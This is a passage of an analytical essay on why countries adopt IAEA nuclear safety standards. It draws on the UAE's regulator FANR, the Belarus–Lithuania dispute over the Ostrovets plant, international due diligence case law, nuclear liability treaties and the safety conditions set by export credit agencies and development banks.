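Thirteen regulators from 12 countries reviewed FANR for the IAEA over ten days in December 2011. They praised the speed of its work and listed its extensive use of IAEA standards as a good practice. This confirms that FANR had adopted the standards, but it is weaker evidence that adoption made the country safer, because the reviewers judged FANR against those same standards. Some reviewers also came from organisations that had helped FANR. An NRC official helped review its regulations, and a KINS official helped review its licensing work.

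The criticisms are more informative because several concern the borrowing itself. FANR's waste rules for nuclear plants cited the IAEA tables on when material can leave regulatory control. The IAEA then revised the values, and FANR put the new ones into its rules for hospitals and industry, so its two sets of rules used different figures. In the hospital and industry rules, FANR also left out an IAEA paragraph whose footnote cited a separate standard on handling waste before disposal, so that standard's detailed requirements did not apply to places such as nuclear medicine departments.

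The IAEA team suggested that FANR train its staff in the technical background of the foreign documents its guides cited, and monitor those documents for changes. FANR also relied on British and American bodies to approve the laboratories that measure workers' radiation doses, and the team recommended that it write its own criteria. The staff of a regulator that borrows a text therefore have to notice when the original changes, and they need to know what a paragraph is for before they leave it out.

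The team also worried about the high proportion of expatriates, which it described as a temporary solution but also a vulnerability, and asked for long-term targets for training Emiratis. KINS, which was helping FANR regulate the company ENEC, also appeared to be providing a service to ENEC, so the team warned FANR to watch for conflicts of interest.

### Other reasons the Emirates had to adopt

A shortage of experts was only one of the Emirates' reasons to follow the standards, and the others are hard to separate from it.

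The government promised to conform to IAEA standards 20 months before ENEC chose KEPCO, so the Korean contract cannot have caused the promise. But officials had consulted supplier countries while writing the policy, and because the government planned to import its reactors, it had reason to reassure the sellers. Lenders are a less likely explanation, because ENEC and KEPCO did not set up the company that raised project finance from commercial lenders until 2016, when most of the rules already existed.

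The policy was also meant to assure other states that the Emirates did not want nuclear weapons. The government gave up enrichment and promised openness, and a commitment to IAEA standards suited that message. But appearances do not seem to have been the whole motive. In December 2011 the Emirates had still not sent the letter supporting the Code of Conduct on radioactive sources, although the reviewers found that the country already followed the Code to a high degree. A government concerned mainly with its image would probably have sent the letter first, since doing so takes almost no effort.

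Peer review probably mattered too. In 2006 an IAEA mission found that the existing radiation law did not clearly define the roles of the five regulators it named. The 2009 law brought their work under one regulator. The mission may have influenced this change, but the reactor programme would have required a strong central regulator anyway.

Without the IAEA's texts, FANR could have copied more from the Americans and Koreans, so the expertise saved (E) in the condition for adoption should count only what the IAEA standards save compared with the next best text. For a rich country buying a Korean reactor, that saving may have been modest. However, the IAEA texts have the advantage of being written for any legal system. The Agency's own guidance warns that a regulator probably cannot use another state's regulations without revising them, because laws and industries differ.

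The case is therefore good evidence of how a new regulator uses the standards, but much weaker evidence of why the government decided to follow them.

### Poorer countries and the conditions on assistance

Burundi, one of the poorest countries in the world, has no nuclear power plant. It mainly needs to regulate radiation sources like those used in hospitals and industry. It has no reactor vendor whose home regulator could share evaluations, and it could not afford to hire consultants on the scale that the United Arab Emirates did. The IAEA planned an advisory mission there for 2025 to review its arrangements for radiation safety and source security. By the end of 2024, the Agency had run projects to develop regulators in 100 countries, including some non-members.

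The IAEA's text may be the most useful model available to a country in Burundi's position, so borrowing from it could save a lot of work. But even borrowing requires some staff. The Agency runs a school that helps governments write national policies on radiation safety, for example, but it is meant for states that are already drafting one and are committed to finishing it. A ministry with nobody to start the draft would struggle to use this help. Adoption may therefore appeal most to regulators with limited capacity and be less practical for those with almost none.

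Poorer countries also have less freedom to decline the standards, because the IAEA's Statute applies them to any work the Agency assists. A hospital that receives a radiotherapy machine through the Agency has to operate it to the standards, even if the country has not adopted them more widely. The IAEA says that in Rays of Hope, its programme to expand cancer treatment in countries that lack it, its safety specialists help regulators finalise new regulations and help ensure that all radiation equipment and procedures meet the standards.

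The legal duty covers only the assisted work, so it does not apply to a second hospital that bought its own machine. But a regulator is unlikely to write a regulation for one machine, and the rules it completes for an assisted project will probably apply to every similar machine in the country.

The condition attached to assistance is closer to an offer than a threat, but when a country accepts, observers cannot tell whether it wanted the expertise or the equipment. Adoption by countries that receive assistance is therefore poor evidence that they chose the standards freely. The Emirates also had Agency projects, for environmental monitoring and for a laboratory to calibrate radiation instruments, but the duty to apply the standards to those projects did not extend to its reactors.

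### Rules without inspectors

A state that copies a regulation still needs people to enforce it. In the IAEA's count for 2024, the published radiation safety profiles of 24 states fell short of "satisfactory". All 24 had access to the same standards as other states, and the Agency offers its members help in applying them, so lack of access to good standards is unlikely to be their main problem.

The IAEA's 2024 reviews of regulators found weaknesses in long-term staff planning, written procedures and coordination with other authorities. Many regulators also struggle to train replacements for staff who retire. The reviews also found difficulties in issuing rules on medical and occupational radiation exposure. The IAEA has published standards on both, so some regulators evidently lack the capacity even to copy existing standards.

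Even in the Emirates, the rules came well before full enforcement. Until December 2011, FANR's inspectors of hospitals and industrial sites issued only safety recommendations, because the rules were new to licence holders and the inspectors needed experience. The inspectors also had no authority to take enforcement action on the spot. The reviewers considered this inappropriate where a life-threatening situation might require an immediate halt.

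According to Viktorsson, FANR had 12 inspectors in November 2012. It had carried out 16 inspections of the nuclear project that year, some with consultants and KINS staff on the teams, and had recorded 46 findings, most of them minor. FANR grew, and by the time it licensed the first reactor to operate in February 2020, it had made more than 180 inspections and sent ENEC's operating company about 2,000 requests for further information. A poorer country could copy FANR's regulations in a few months, but it would still have to find the money and people for a decade of recruitment and training.

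### Whether borrowing declines as regulators grow

The United Arab Emirates fits poorly with the prediction that regulators rely less on the standards as they hire and train staff. All four reactors at Barakah are in commercial operation (Sharjah24, *UAE presents 10th report on nuclear safety at IAEA*, 2026), and FANR, the country's nuclear regulator, has more than a decade of experience. Yet the latest national report still emphasises alignment with IAEA standards (Gulf News, *UAE showcases nuclear safety progress at international review meeting*).

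FANR's role has changed more than its use of the standards. The regulator once depended on foreign expertise and now helps direct how the IAEA assists others. In July 2026 one of its directors chaired a meeting of the leaders of the IAEA committee on building regulators' capacity, according to Aletihad's *UAE leads international efforts to strengthen nuclear, radiation regulatory capacity* (2026).

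New technology can also leave an experienced regulator short of experts again. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Viktorsson, by then FANR's director general, wanted to work with Korea on rules for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. Few regulators have licensed one, so even a well-staffed agency has reason to borrow expertise from others.

Evidence from established regulators only partly supports the prediction. Britain's regulator compares its own rules with the standards, as one would expect of a regulator with many experts. But the Dutch authorities copied the standards despite decades of experience, and Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* lists aligning national rules with the latest IAEA standards among the points of the 2025 review in China.

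The Dutch regulator may copy rules to save money. Writing a full set of reactor rules costs about as much for one plant as for fifty, and the Netherlands has only one in operation. Copying can therefore make sense even for a regulator with the skill to write its own rules. Cost does not explain China's case, because China has one of the largest reactor fleets in the world and could easily spread the expense. Its regulator must have other reasons for keeping its rules close to the IAEA's.

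## Legitimacy and protection against legal claims

An international standard can help a regulator defend its rules to people who had no part in writing them, even if the regulator can write good rules of its own, as China's can. Residents near a planned reactor and neighbouring governments both want to know why they should trust it, and those governments can complain to others if the answer is poor. After an accident, a court may have to decide whether someone was careless. The standard can help there too, but less than one might expect, because nuclear law makes plant operators pay for accidents whether or not they took care.

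### Defending a reactor to the public and the neighbours

Few voters or foreign ministers can assess a reactor's cooling system, but most can tell whether a government wrote its own safety rules or adopted rules that experts from many countries agreed on. A minister who follows the IAEA's standards can cite them in response to criticism, and critics then have to dispute the experts' judgment as well as the minister's. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, used its commitment to the standards to win confidence abroad.

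A dispute over Belarus's first nuclear power plant tested this kind of defence. The plant, near Ostrovets, has two Russian-designed reactors and lies 20.4 km from the Lithuanian border, according to its operator, Belarusian NPP. Lithuania tried to stop the plant's construction and later its operation. It objected to the risk of an accident so close to its capital, Vilnius, and to the spread of Russian influence over energy in the Baltic region.

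*Lietuvos opozicijos Astravo atominei elektrinei (de)legitimacija per Tarptautinę atominės energijos agentūrą* (Juozaitis, 2020) traces how Lithuania used the IAEA in this campaign. From 2010 Lithuanian leaders insisted that the plant meet international standards, and they later demanded that Belarus apply the IAEA's recommendations and invite its review missions. They described the Agency as impartial and its missions as an objective test of safety. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Lithuania also supported proposals to make the standards binding, require states to invite missions, and publish the results.

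Lithuania then used the standards as evidence against the plant. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lithuania calls on International Atomic Energy Agency to take action* describes a letter to the Agency. In it, Lithuania complained that Belarus had not fully carried out the recommendations of missions in 2012, 2016 and 2018, that its rules on emergency preparedness fell short of the latest IAEA standards, and that it had restricted the scope of a mission that examined the site in 2017.

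The Lithuanian government also faced pressure at home, where a protest movement accused it of doing too little about the Ostrovets plant. In June 2017 parliament passed a law declaring the plant unsafe and a threat to national security, the environment and public health. When the first reactor began generating in November 2020, Lithuania's grid operator halted electricity trade over the lines to Belarus. A government that cuts off trade with a neighbour needs a stronger justification than disliking its energy policy, and other countries can recognise a breach of international standards as one.

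Belarus also appealed to the IAEA's authority at a meeting of the parties to the Espoo Convention, a treaty that requires states to assess the cross-border effects of large projects. Its delegation described the country's work with the IAEA and the results of the Agency's missions, according to Belarus.by's *Belarus urges to prevent political manipulation of Espoo Convention instruments*.

Belarus got more out of the Agency than Lithuania did. Juozaitis found 21 statements by IAEA directors general that mentioned Belarus while it was developing the plant. Seven supported the programme and none criticised it. In 2016 Yukiya Amano, then director general, called Belarus the most advanced of the countries new to nuclear power. Nine review missions had visited, and the Agency had published seven of their reports. The reports contained specific recommendations, but their summaries and conclusions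 were mostly favourable. Each mission examined only one part of the system, such as emergency planning, whereas the Agency's public statements often gave a general impression of safety.

Juozaitis concluded that the IAEA had legitimised the Belarusian programme rather than Lithuania's opposition to it. The study measured the tone of the Agency's publications, focusing on the parts of its reports that a non-expert would read, but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Lithuania remained opposed, and in March 2026, after Belarusian officials had raised the possibility of a third reactor, it told other EU governments that Belarus had chosen the site without complying with modern international safety standards. The Council of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026) records the complaint.

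Sceptics have less reason to trust an endorsement from a body that almost never withholds one. Juozaitis argues that the Agency's leaders have an institutional interest in new plants because these help to justify the Agency's existence. Polite summaries may reassure investors and undecided governments, but a hostile neighbouring state will read the recommendations as well.

Lithuania obtained a formal finding against Belarus under a binding treaty, the Espoo Convention. In February 2019 the parties decided that Belarus's environmental documents did "not provide sufficient information to support and justify" its choice of site, as quoted in Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*. The Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that the Convention contains no test of sufficiency, and the plant opened despite the finding.

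The dispute shows that both sides valued the standards as an argument, but it is weaker evidence that Belarus adopted them to gain legitimacy. Belarus was building its first plant and needed outside expertise, so it would probably have invited the IAEA's missions even if Lithuania had said nothing.

### Due diligence: the care a state owes its neighbours

International law requires states to prevent activities on their territory from causing significant harm to other states. An arbitral tribunal recognised this duty in 1941, in a dispute between the United States and Canada over smelter fumes. A state meets the duty by taking proper care, which lawyers call due diligence, and is then not at fault even if an accident causes harm.

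A country that sues its neighbour over a reactor accident has to prove both that it suffered damage and that the neighbour failed to do what a careful state would have done. To argue the second point, both sides need a description of how a careful state acts, and a written international standard may supply one.

The leading case is *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), in which Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river the countries share. The Court applied a 1975 treaty between them, which required each country to prevent pollution through rules "in keeping, where relevant, with the guidelines and recommendations of international technical bodies". Both countries therefore had to take account of guidance that would not otherwise have bound them.

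Argentina relied on United Nations principles for environmental impact assessment. The Court accepted that Uruguay had to take them into account, but they were too vague to help Argentina much. Under the principles, the detail of an assessment should be in proportion to the likely effects, but they set no minimum contents, so the Court left each state to decide what an assessment must include.

A more precise document helped Uruguay. Argentina and Uruguay both treated a European Commission reference document on pulp and paper technology as the industry standard, although neither country belongs to the European Union. The Court compared the one mill in operation with this standard and found no evidence that the mill's technology fell short. Uruguay also had extensive monitoring data. On one day in January 2008, chlorinated compounds in the mill's waste water reached 13 milligrams per litre,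 against a limit of 6, but the Court had no convincing evidence of a lasting problem. The Court held that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate with Argentina, but not its duty to prevent pollution.

The International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance" and supervise the companies concerned, so good rules alone would not have protected Uruguay. Adopting a standard without enforcing it is therefore a poor legal defence, at least if the other side can discover the lack of enforcement.

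*Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, concerns companies that mine the deep seabed under a state's sponsorship. It describes due diligence as a "variable concept" because precautions that are adequate today may be inadequate after new scientific findings, and because riskier activities require more care. Under the law of the sea treaty, a sponsoring state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage that the company causes.

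The chamber also explained how non-binding texts can acquire legal force. The non-binding Rio Declaration of 1992 calls on states to take precautions against serious environmental damage even when the science is uncertain. Regulations on seabed mining later made that approach compulsory. The newest regulations also required "best environmental practices", and the chamber took this as a sign that such practices had become part of due diligence. It suggested reading the older regulations the same way.

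In both cases, a binding text had brought in the non-binding one. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no clause like the one in the river treaty, so neither decision shows that a court would have to consider the IAEA's standards. ITLOS (2024), an advisory opinion on climate change, comes closer to showing this. It lists relevant international rules and standards among the factors that determine due diligence in general, along with scientific and technological information, the risk of harm and the urgency of acting. The tribunal added that the required care can be stricter when pollution crosses a border, and that a state cannot decide for itself how much care is enough. However, the standards it then discussed came mainly from climate treaties, such as the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

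### What the 2025 climate opinion says about non-binding standards

The International Court of Justice directly addressed non-binding standards in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). In paragraphs 280 to 300, the Court divides due diligence into seven elements: appropriate measures, scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, a state's capabilities, precaution, risk assessment, and notifying and consulting other states.

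In the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change, only one of the three paragraphs on rules and standards, paragraph 287, deals with the weight of technical standards. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam project on the Danube, the Court had ruled that anyone evaluating environmental risks must consider current standards. In the advisory opinion, it applied this to due diligence on climate change and added that current standards "may arise from binding and non-binding norms". They may be found in certain decisions of the climate treaties' governing conferences and in "recommended technical norms and practices, as appropriate".

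In paragraph 288, the Court says those conference decisions may also help to prove a rule of customary law, meaning law that arises from what states generally do in the belief that they are obliged to. The Court did not extend this to technical norms. Paragraph 289 is about the relation between duties to act and duties to notify and consult, and does not mention the weight of standards.

A relevant non-binding standard therefore has to be part of the assessment. But the Court did not hold that a state breaks the law by departing from such a standard, or that following one is enough to comply with the law. It also did not explain how to choose between conflicting standards.

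The Court gave treaties more weight. It said that full compliance in good faith with the climate treaties "suggests" that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties, but does not prove it. A state that has not joined those treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its conduct is lawful. The Court said this only about treaties. If the same burden applied to the IAEA's standards, governments would have a strong reason to adopt them, because a government that ignored them would have to show that its conduct was lawful.

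The care a state must take also depends on its means. A rich state has to do more than a poor one, and the requirement rises as a country develops. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to take precautions, although limited means do not excuse it altogether. A claimant could expect closer adherence to an IAEA standard from France than from Burundi.

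None of these four decisions involved a reactor, and the three opinions are advisory, though the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Implications from the ICJ's Climate Opinion for Sovereigns and Businesses* (2025) notes that the climate opinion has substantial persuasive authority. That opinion could still be applied to nuclear safety fairly easily, because the IAEA's standards are recommended technical norms and are far more specific than the principles that failed to help Argentina.

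### Why following a standard does not protect the operator

Most claims after a reactor accident would come from people and businesses against the plant's operator. Many of these claims fall under treaties, mainly the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers mostly Western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to states worldwide. Japan and South Korea belong to neither but have similar national laws.

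The nuclear liability treaties make the operator liable without fault. Claimants must prove that the accident caused their losses, but not that anyone was careless. The operator has very few defences, such as war or insurrection. In exchange, the treaties let countries cap the operator's liability, set time limits for claims, and protect the reactor supplier from being sued by victims. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and if that is not enough, the state must cover the difference up to the liability limit.

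An operator that has followed every IAEA standard owes victims as much as one that has followed none, because the court does not consider compliance. Following the standards may still save the operator money by preventing an accident or reassuring an insurer, but it does not reduce the compensation owed after an accident or spare the state from topping it up.

Belarus and Lithuania both belong to the Vienna Convention. Lithuanians harmed by an accident at Ostrovets would normally have to claim in Belarusian courts, but would not have to show that Belarus had departed from any standard.

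### The legal and political risks that remain

The Vienna Convention leaves states free to make claims against each other under general international law. A record of applying the IAEA's standards could help a government show due diligence in such a case. But these claims are rare. No state brought an international claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, even though the fallout spread across Europe and the Soviet Union belonged to neither liability treaty. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, as Argentina and Uruguay had in their river treaty. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires parties that disagree to consult each other.

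A calculation with invented figures shows roughly how much legal protection might be worth. Let a be the yearly chance of an accident that leads to a claim between states, and L the amount at stake. Let u be the chance that the state facing the claim loses if it has not adopted the standards, and v the chance that it loses if it has adopted and applied them. Legal protection is then worth a(u − v)L a year. If a is 1 in 100,000, L is $100 billion, u is 50 per cent and v is 20 per cent, the protection is worth $300,000 a year. In the earlier example, the small embarking country valued legal and political protection together at $5 million. On these figures, nearly all of that value would have to come from benefits other than protection against claims by foreign states.

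National courts are a more immediate concern because residents in many countries can challenge a reactor's licence or ask a judge to stop it operating. Judges are rarely engineers, but a regulator that has followed international standards can argue that its decision was reasonable without asking the court to redo the technical work.

Residents can also use the same standards in court. In March 2021 a district court in Mito, Japan, barred the Tokai No. 2 reactor from operating because local authorities had not prepared adequate evacuation plans for the more than 900,000 people living within 30 km. The court drew on the IAEA's concept of defence in depth, which has five successive layers of protection, the last being emergency response outside the plant. Japan's nuclear regulator did not review evacuation plans when it approved reactors, so the plant could satisfy the regulator and still fail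 the court's test. The operator appealed.

Regulators can face political blame for falling short of international standards even when no court is involved. After the Fukushima accident, a commission of inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament criticised the regulators for failing to bring their rules up to international standards. In 2012 Japan created a new regulator and amended its basic law on atomic energy to require that safety measures take account of established international standards. Japan may have turned to these standards to restore public trust, or simply because the accident had shown that its old rules were inadequate.

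Neither the Emirati nor the Belarusian case includes direct evidence, such as a statement by a minister or in an official paper, that the government adopted the standards for fear of being sued. This absence proves little, since governments seldom publish their lawyers' advice and would not advertise such a motive. The dates are more informative, because the Emirates made their promise in 2008, before any of the four decisions. Those rulings therefore cannot have prompted it, although the underlying duty was much older. Belarus cited the IAEA's missions when it had to answer for its conduct before the parties to a treaty. This shows that a state will use the standards in its defence once accused, but not that it adopts them for that purpose.

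### Whether adoption creates exposure

Endorsing a standard can also make a government easier to challenge. If the government has promised to follow a specific text, a claimant no longer has to argue about what a careful state would do. Review missions add to the problem because they produce lists of shortcomings in the Agency's name. Lithuania used the missions' recommendations to Belarus against the Belarusian government.

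The Fukushima inquiry found that fears of lawsuits and public alarm had contributed to resistance to stricter safety standards in Japan. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, resisted new safety regulations partly because it thought they would weaken its position in possible lawsuits. If the company accepted that a reactor needed better protection, opponents could ask why the reactor had been running without it. In 2006, when a government commission considered bringing Japan's emergency planning closer to IAEA standards, the nuclear safety agency objected that the change would make residents anxious. This is better evidence of motive than any evidence that states adopt standards to gain legitimacy or legal protection, and it suggests that these concerns lead them to reject standards instead. However, Japan already had dozens of reactors, whereas a country starting a nuclear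 power programme has no old plants that a new standard could discredit.

The legal part of this fear is easy to exaggerate when the claimant is another state. After the climate opinion, a court assessing due diligence would probably consider a relevant IAEA standard whether or not the government had endorsed it. Suppose a state that adopted the rules only on paper has a 70 per cent chance of losing, compared with 50 per cent for one that never adopted them. With the same invented figures as before, paper adoption adds $200,000 a year to its expected losses. If the court would judge both states against the same text, the gap and the added losses shrink.

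National courts may give endorsement more weight, because residents can enforce the specific requirements of a standard once it is part of domestic law. Governments can limit this risk by endorsing standards without promising full compliance, as in the Emirati nuclear law and the letters supporting the Code of Conduct on radioactive sources. A government that uses such wording can still cite the standards in its own defence, but a claimant would struggle to hold it to any particular requirement.

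## Conditions set by reactor vendors and lenders

A bank lending billions of dollars for a reactor can write the IAEA's standards into the loan contract rather than accept a vague promise to support them. The borrower then has to follow the standards or risk losing the money.

### Why buyers need outside money

A conventional nuclear plant has an upfront cost of $8 billion to more than $20 billion, according to World Bank slides on nuclear finance (2025). Studies of the site, design and environmental effects cost tens of millions of dollars before anyone will lend. A country new to nuclear power also needs a regulator and other institutions, which the IAEA estimates can cost as much as $2.5 billion over ten years.

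Construction often takes most of a decade, during which the plant earns nothing and interest accumulates. According to the World Bank's slides, the private sector has not provided project finance for nuclear plants, meaning loans to be repaid from a plant's future income. Commercial banks did lend to the company behind the Emirati reactors, but two state-controlled companies owned it. Most buyers therefore depend on their own government or the seller's. The seller's government usually lends through an export credit agency, which lends to foreign buyers of its country's exports or guarantees their loans. Companies from five countries (Russia, China, South Korea, France and the United States) offer nearly all the large reactors for export, so a buyer that rejects one lender's terms has few others to try.

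A country that borrows $10 billion and repays it in equal yearly instalments over 22 years pays about $760 million a year at 5 per cent interest and $980 million at 8 per cent. The lower rate saves nearly $5 billion in all, about twice the IAEA's upper estimate for building the institutions. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the country has to pay for its regulator years before the savings begin. Even so, the savings could cover much of the cost of applying the standards.

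### From tender to loan

South Africa is near the start of this process. It has run two reactors at Koeberg since the mid-1980s and plans another 5,200 megawatts of nuclear capacity. On 3 December 2026 the electricity minister invited public comment on the purchase, according to SAnews' *Electricity Minister calls for comments on procurement of 5 200MW new nuclear* (2026). Eskom, the state power company, will run a competitive procurement. The minister wants a final decision by the end of April 2027 and the new capacity by 2039, as World Nuclear News' *South Africa moving ahead on new nuclear plans* (2026) reported.

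Projects that go to tender and borrow from an export credit agency usually pass through the stages below. A vendor that brings its own finance may negotiate directly with the government, without a tender.

| Stage | What happens | Where IAEA standards can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The government plans the programme and drafts laws | IAEA teams compare the plans with the Agency's guidance |
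| Tender | The buyer tells bidders which safety rules the plant must meet | The buyer names the standards in its specifications |
| Early financing talks | The agency sends non-binding letters about possible terms | Light checks only |
| Final loan decision | The agency reviews the whole project | The agency compares the project with the standards and sets conditions |
| Construction | The agency pays out the loan in stages | The agency monitors the conditions and can hold back payments |
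| Operation | The borrower repays the loan | The national regulator enforces its rules and the agency reads reports |

A lender's requirement that a buyer follow the standards matters more when the buyer would otherwise have left them out, because a buyer that has already named them in its tender gives up little by agreeing.

Rwanda's timing fits the idea that countries turn to the standards shortly before a purchase. *World Bank Funding Shift Opens Door for Africa's Small Nuclear Plants* (Abayomi, 2026) reports that the IAEA completed a first-phase review of Rwanda's nuclear infrastructure in March 2026 and that Rwanda signed an agreement for small reactors with the American company Holtec in May. But the IAEA advises every newcomer to have such a review early on, so Rwanda might have invited one even with no vendor in mind.

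### The US Export-Import Bank's conditions

The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) sets some of the most explicit conditions. It can finance up to 85 per cent of an American export contract, plus some local costs and interest during construction. The buyer has up to 22 years after construction to repay.

EXIM makes its nuclear credits conditional on compliance with IAEA safety standards and guides on the regulatory regime, siting, design, construction, commissioning and operation. The standards on the regulatory regime affect national law the most, because only a government can set up an independent regulator, whereas a company can build a plant to the IAEA's design standards without new legislation.

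The project must also meet EXIM's environmental guidelines and the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. The host government must have signed the nuclear cooperation agreement that American law requires, and EXIM expects it to have joined the relevant treaties on nuclear liability. A country that changes its nuclear law to qualify may therefore be responding to several demands at once.

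A condition as broad as "IAEA standards on design" does not tell a loan officer what to check. Ex-Im Bank's *Nuclear Guidelines*, from the early 2000s, turned it into a checklist for projects with American reactors:

- **Regulator:** The country needed a nuclear legal code and an independent, qualified regulator. Licensing was to follow the IAEA's requirements on legal and governmental infrastructure and four named guides, covering staffing, safety assessment, inspection and documentation.
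- **Site and design:** The applicant needed a site investigation and a safety analysis, and had to give the bank copies on request. The guidelines named the IAEA volumes on each subject.
- **Operation:** The bank wanted evidence of approved plans for emergencies, evacuation and waste, and of enough trained and licensed staff.
- **Environment:** The project needed a monitoring station at or near the site, and limits on radioactive releases comparable to the IAEA's.

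Under the checklist, the bank asked for no more information about the safety of a standard design if the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had certified it, unless local conditions required major changes. This certification largely replaced the IAEA's design standards for American reactors.

A second table in Ex-Im Bank's *Nuclear Guidelines* covered American equipment for plants with Canadian, French, Korean or other foreign reactors. These plants qualified if they met "basic IAEA safety standards", as shown by features such as an adequate containment structure and emergency core cooling. The bank could also ask an independent consultant to review the design. The table did not cover Soviet-designed reactors.

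The checklist was easy to use because it named individual volumes, but this also made it age quickly. The IAEA has since replaced all the main Requirements the checklist cited. EXIM's current conditions refer to subjects instead of numbered volumes, so they stay up to date but give a borrower less idea of what the bank will examine.

### What the OECD's rules add

Export credit agencies help their countries' exporters win orders, so each has a reason to offer easier terms than its rivals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has one agreement to limit competition on financial terms and another on environmental and social checks.

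The Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits limits interest rates, repayment periods and other financial terms. OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings* calls it a "gentlemen's agreement". In July 2023 its participants raised the maximum repayment period for nuclear plants from 18 to 22 years. The participants include the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not Russia or China.

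The second agreement, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches for Officially Supported Export Credits* (2024), lists nuclear power stations among projects that may cause serious and irreversible harm. Before supporting one, an export credit agency should require an environmental and social impact assessment and ensure that the public can read it, or a summary, at least 30 days before the final decision. The agency should also compare the project with the main nuclear safety treaties and the relevant IAEA standards, using the edition current at the time.

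The project should then meet those standards. An agency may make an exception but must explain its reasons to the other agencies. If it attaches conditions to the loan, it should monitor compliance and respond to breaches as the contract provides.

OECD's *Environmental and social due diligence* notes that the Recommendation is not legally binding either. It recommends that lenders apply standards that are themselves non-binding, and these become binding only when a lender and a borrower sign a contract that includes them. The main effect is to limit the buyer's alternatives, because a country that dislikes EXIM's safety conditions will probably find similar ones at French or South Korean lenders.

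Under the OECD rules, agencies can use other recognised standards if these are stricter, and some standards allow different ways of meeting their aims. The rules apply the standards mainly to the project rather than to the country's laws, so EXIM's condition on the regulatory regime goes further than the OECD text.

The OECD's review of the Recommendation (2024) found that agencies generally applied it consistently. Between 2017 and 2021, agencies in 24 countries supported 150 projects in the Recommendation's highest-risk category, across all industries. The review relied heavily on the agencies' own reports, and its totals do not show how often a safety condition changed a project. All OECD members and no other countries had accepted the Recommendation, although China, India and several others had been invited to meetings.

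### Development banks: new policies, few loans

The World Bank has made only one loan for a nuclear plant. In 1959 it lent $40 million for the Garigliano power station in Italy, according to Nuclear News' *World Bank and IAEA partnership at one year* (2026). It formally banned nuclear lending in 2013 and lifted the ban in June 2025.

Later that month the Bank signed an agreement with the IAEA. The World Bank (2025) listed three areas of cooperation: building its knowledge of nuclear power, extending the lives of existing plants, and speeding up the development of small modular reactors. None of these is a lending condition. The World Bank's *Nuclear Energy* says the partnership lets the Bank draw on IAEA standards, and that a credible programme needs an independent regulator. NEI Magazine reported that in January 2026 one of the Bank's energy specialists spoke of financing projects "aligned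 with IAEA standards". That suggests what the conditions will be, but borrowers have yet to test them.

The IAEA has made similar arrangements with the Asian Development Bank and the OPEC Fund for International Development. Both sent experts to the January workshop in Vienna, as did the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD).

Lending has moved more slowly. In May 2026 the World Bank was in exploratory talks with Eskom about South Africa's new reactors. In September the US Treasury Secretary told lawmakers that the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, had made nuclear finance a priority, according to IANS's *Ajay Banga makes nuclear energy World Bank priority* (2026). As of early December, the Bank appears not to have announced a second nuclear loan.

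In July 2026 the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, approved a loan of €800 million to refurbish the first reactor at Cernavoda in Romania (World Nuclear News' *European Investment Bank agrees to Cernavoda refurb loan* (2026)). It released half in November, while negotiations with export credit agencies and other lenders continued over the rest of the €3.1 billion cost, according to Romania Journal's *EIB Releases €400M for Cernavoda Nuclear Reactor Upgrade* (2026). Romania has run the reactor since 1996 and has to follow binding EU directives on nuclear safety, so the loan can hardly explain why the country adopted international standards.

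The World Bank plans to direct its nuclear finance mainly to countries that already have nuclear programmes. Development banks may therefore lend first to the countries that have already adopted the most international safety standards.

Newcomers will mostly get advice, although the Bank's slides suggest some money too. The slides single out middle-income countries that have hosted an IAEA infrastructure review, such as Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and this gives other governments a reason to invite one. They also mention development policy financing, in which a bank pays into a government's budget in return for agreed reforms. Participants at the Vienna workshop discussed using such loans to help countries write nuclear safety commitments into national law, which would come close to paying countries directly to adopt the standards.

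### What vendors want from a buyer's rules

A reactor company spends years getting its home regulator to approve a design and recovers the cost by building the same design repeatedly. A buyer with different rules may demand changes to components, drawings and safety analyses, so sales are easier where rules are similar. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the regulator could draw on Korean evaluations for much of the reactor's design.

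At an IAEA ministerial conference in South Korea on 28 October 2026, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, called for internationally aligned regulation. Its director general, Sama Bilbao y León, asked regulators to rely more on assessments by trusted counterparts and to harmonise codes, standards and supply-chain requirements. She also asked for proportionate, timely procedures and investment in regulators' expertise. She said the industry was not seeking lower safety standards.

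The association's members would save money if governments agreed, and "proportionate" can be a euphemism for less demanding. But the request for more expertise is believable, because a regulator with too few specialists can delay a project for years and an accident anywhere would damage every vendor's sales.

The IAEA's standards give vendors only part of what they want, because two regulators can meet the same Requirement in different ways. Britain and the United States both accept the standards as a basis for safety, but Britain finished assessing the American AP1000 reactor in 2017, more than five years after US regulators certified the final design. The vendor, Westinghouse, paused the British work for part of that time.

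A vendor would often save more if the buyer copied the rules of the vendor's own country. But copying American or Russian rules before the tender would favour one bidder, so a government that wants several is better served by the IAEA's standards, which aren't tied to any vendor.

### Reactors financed by Russia

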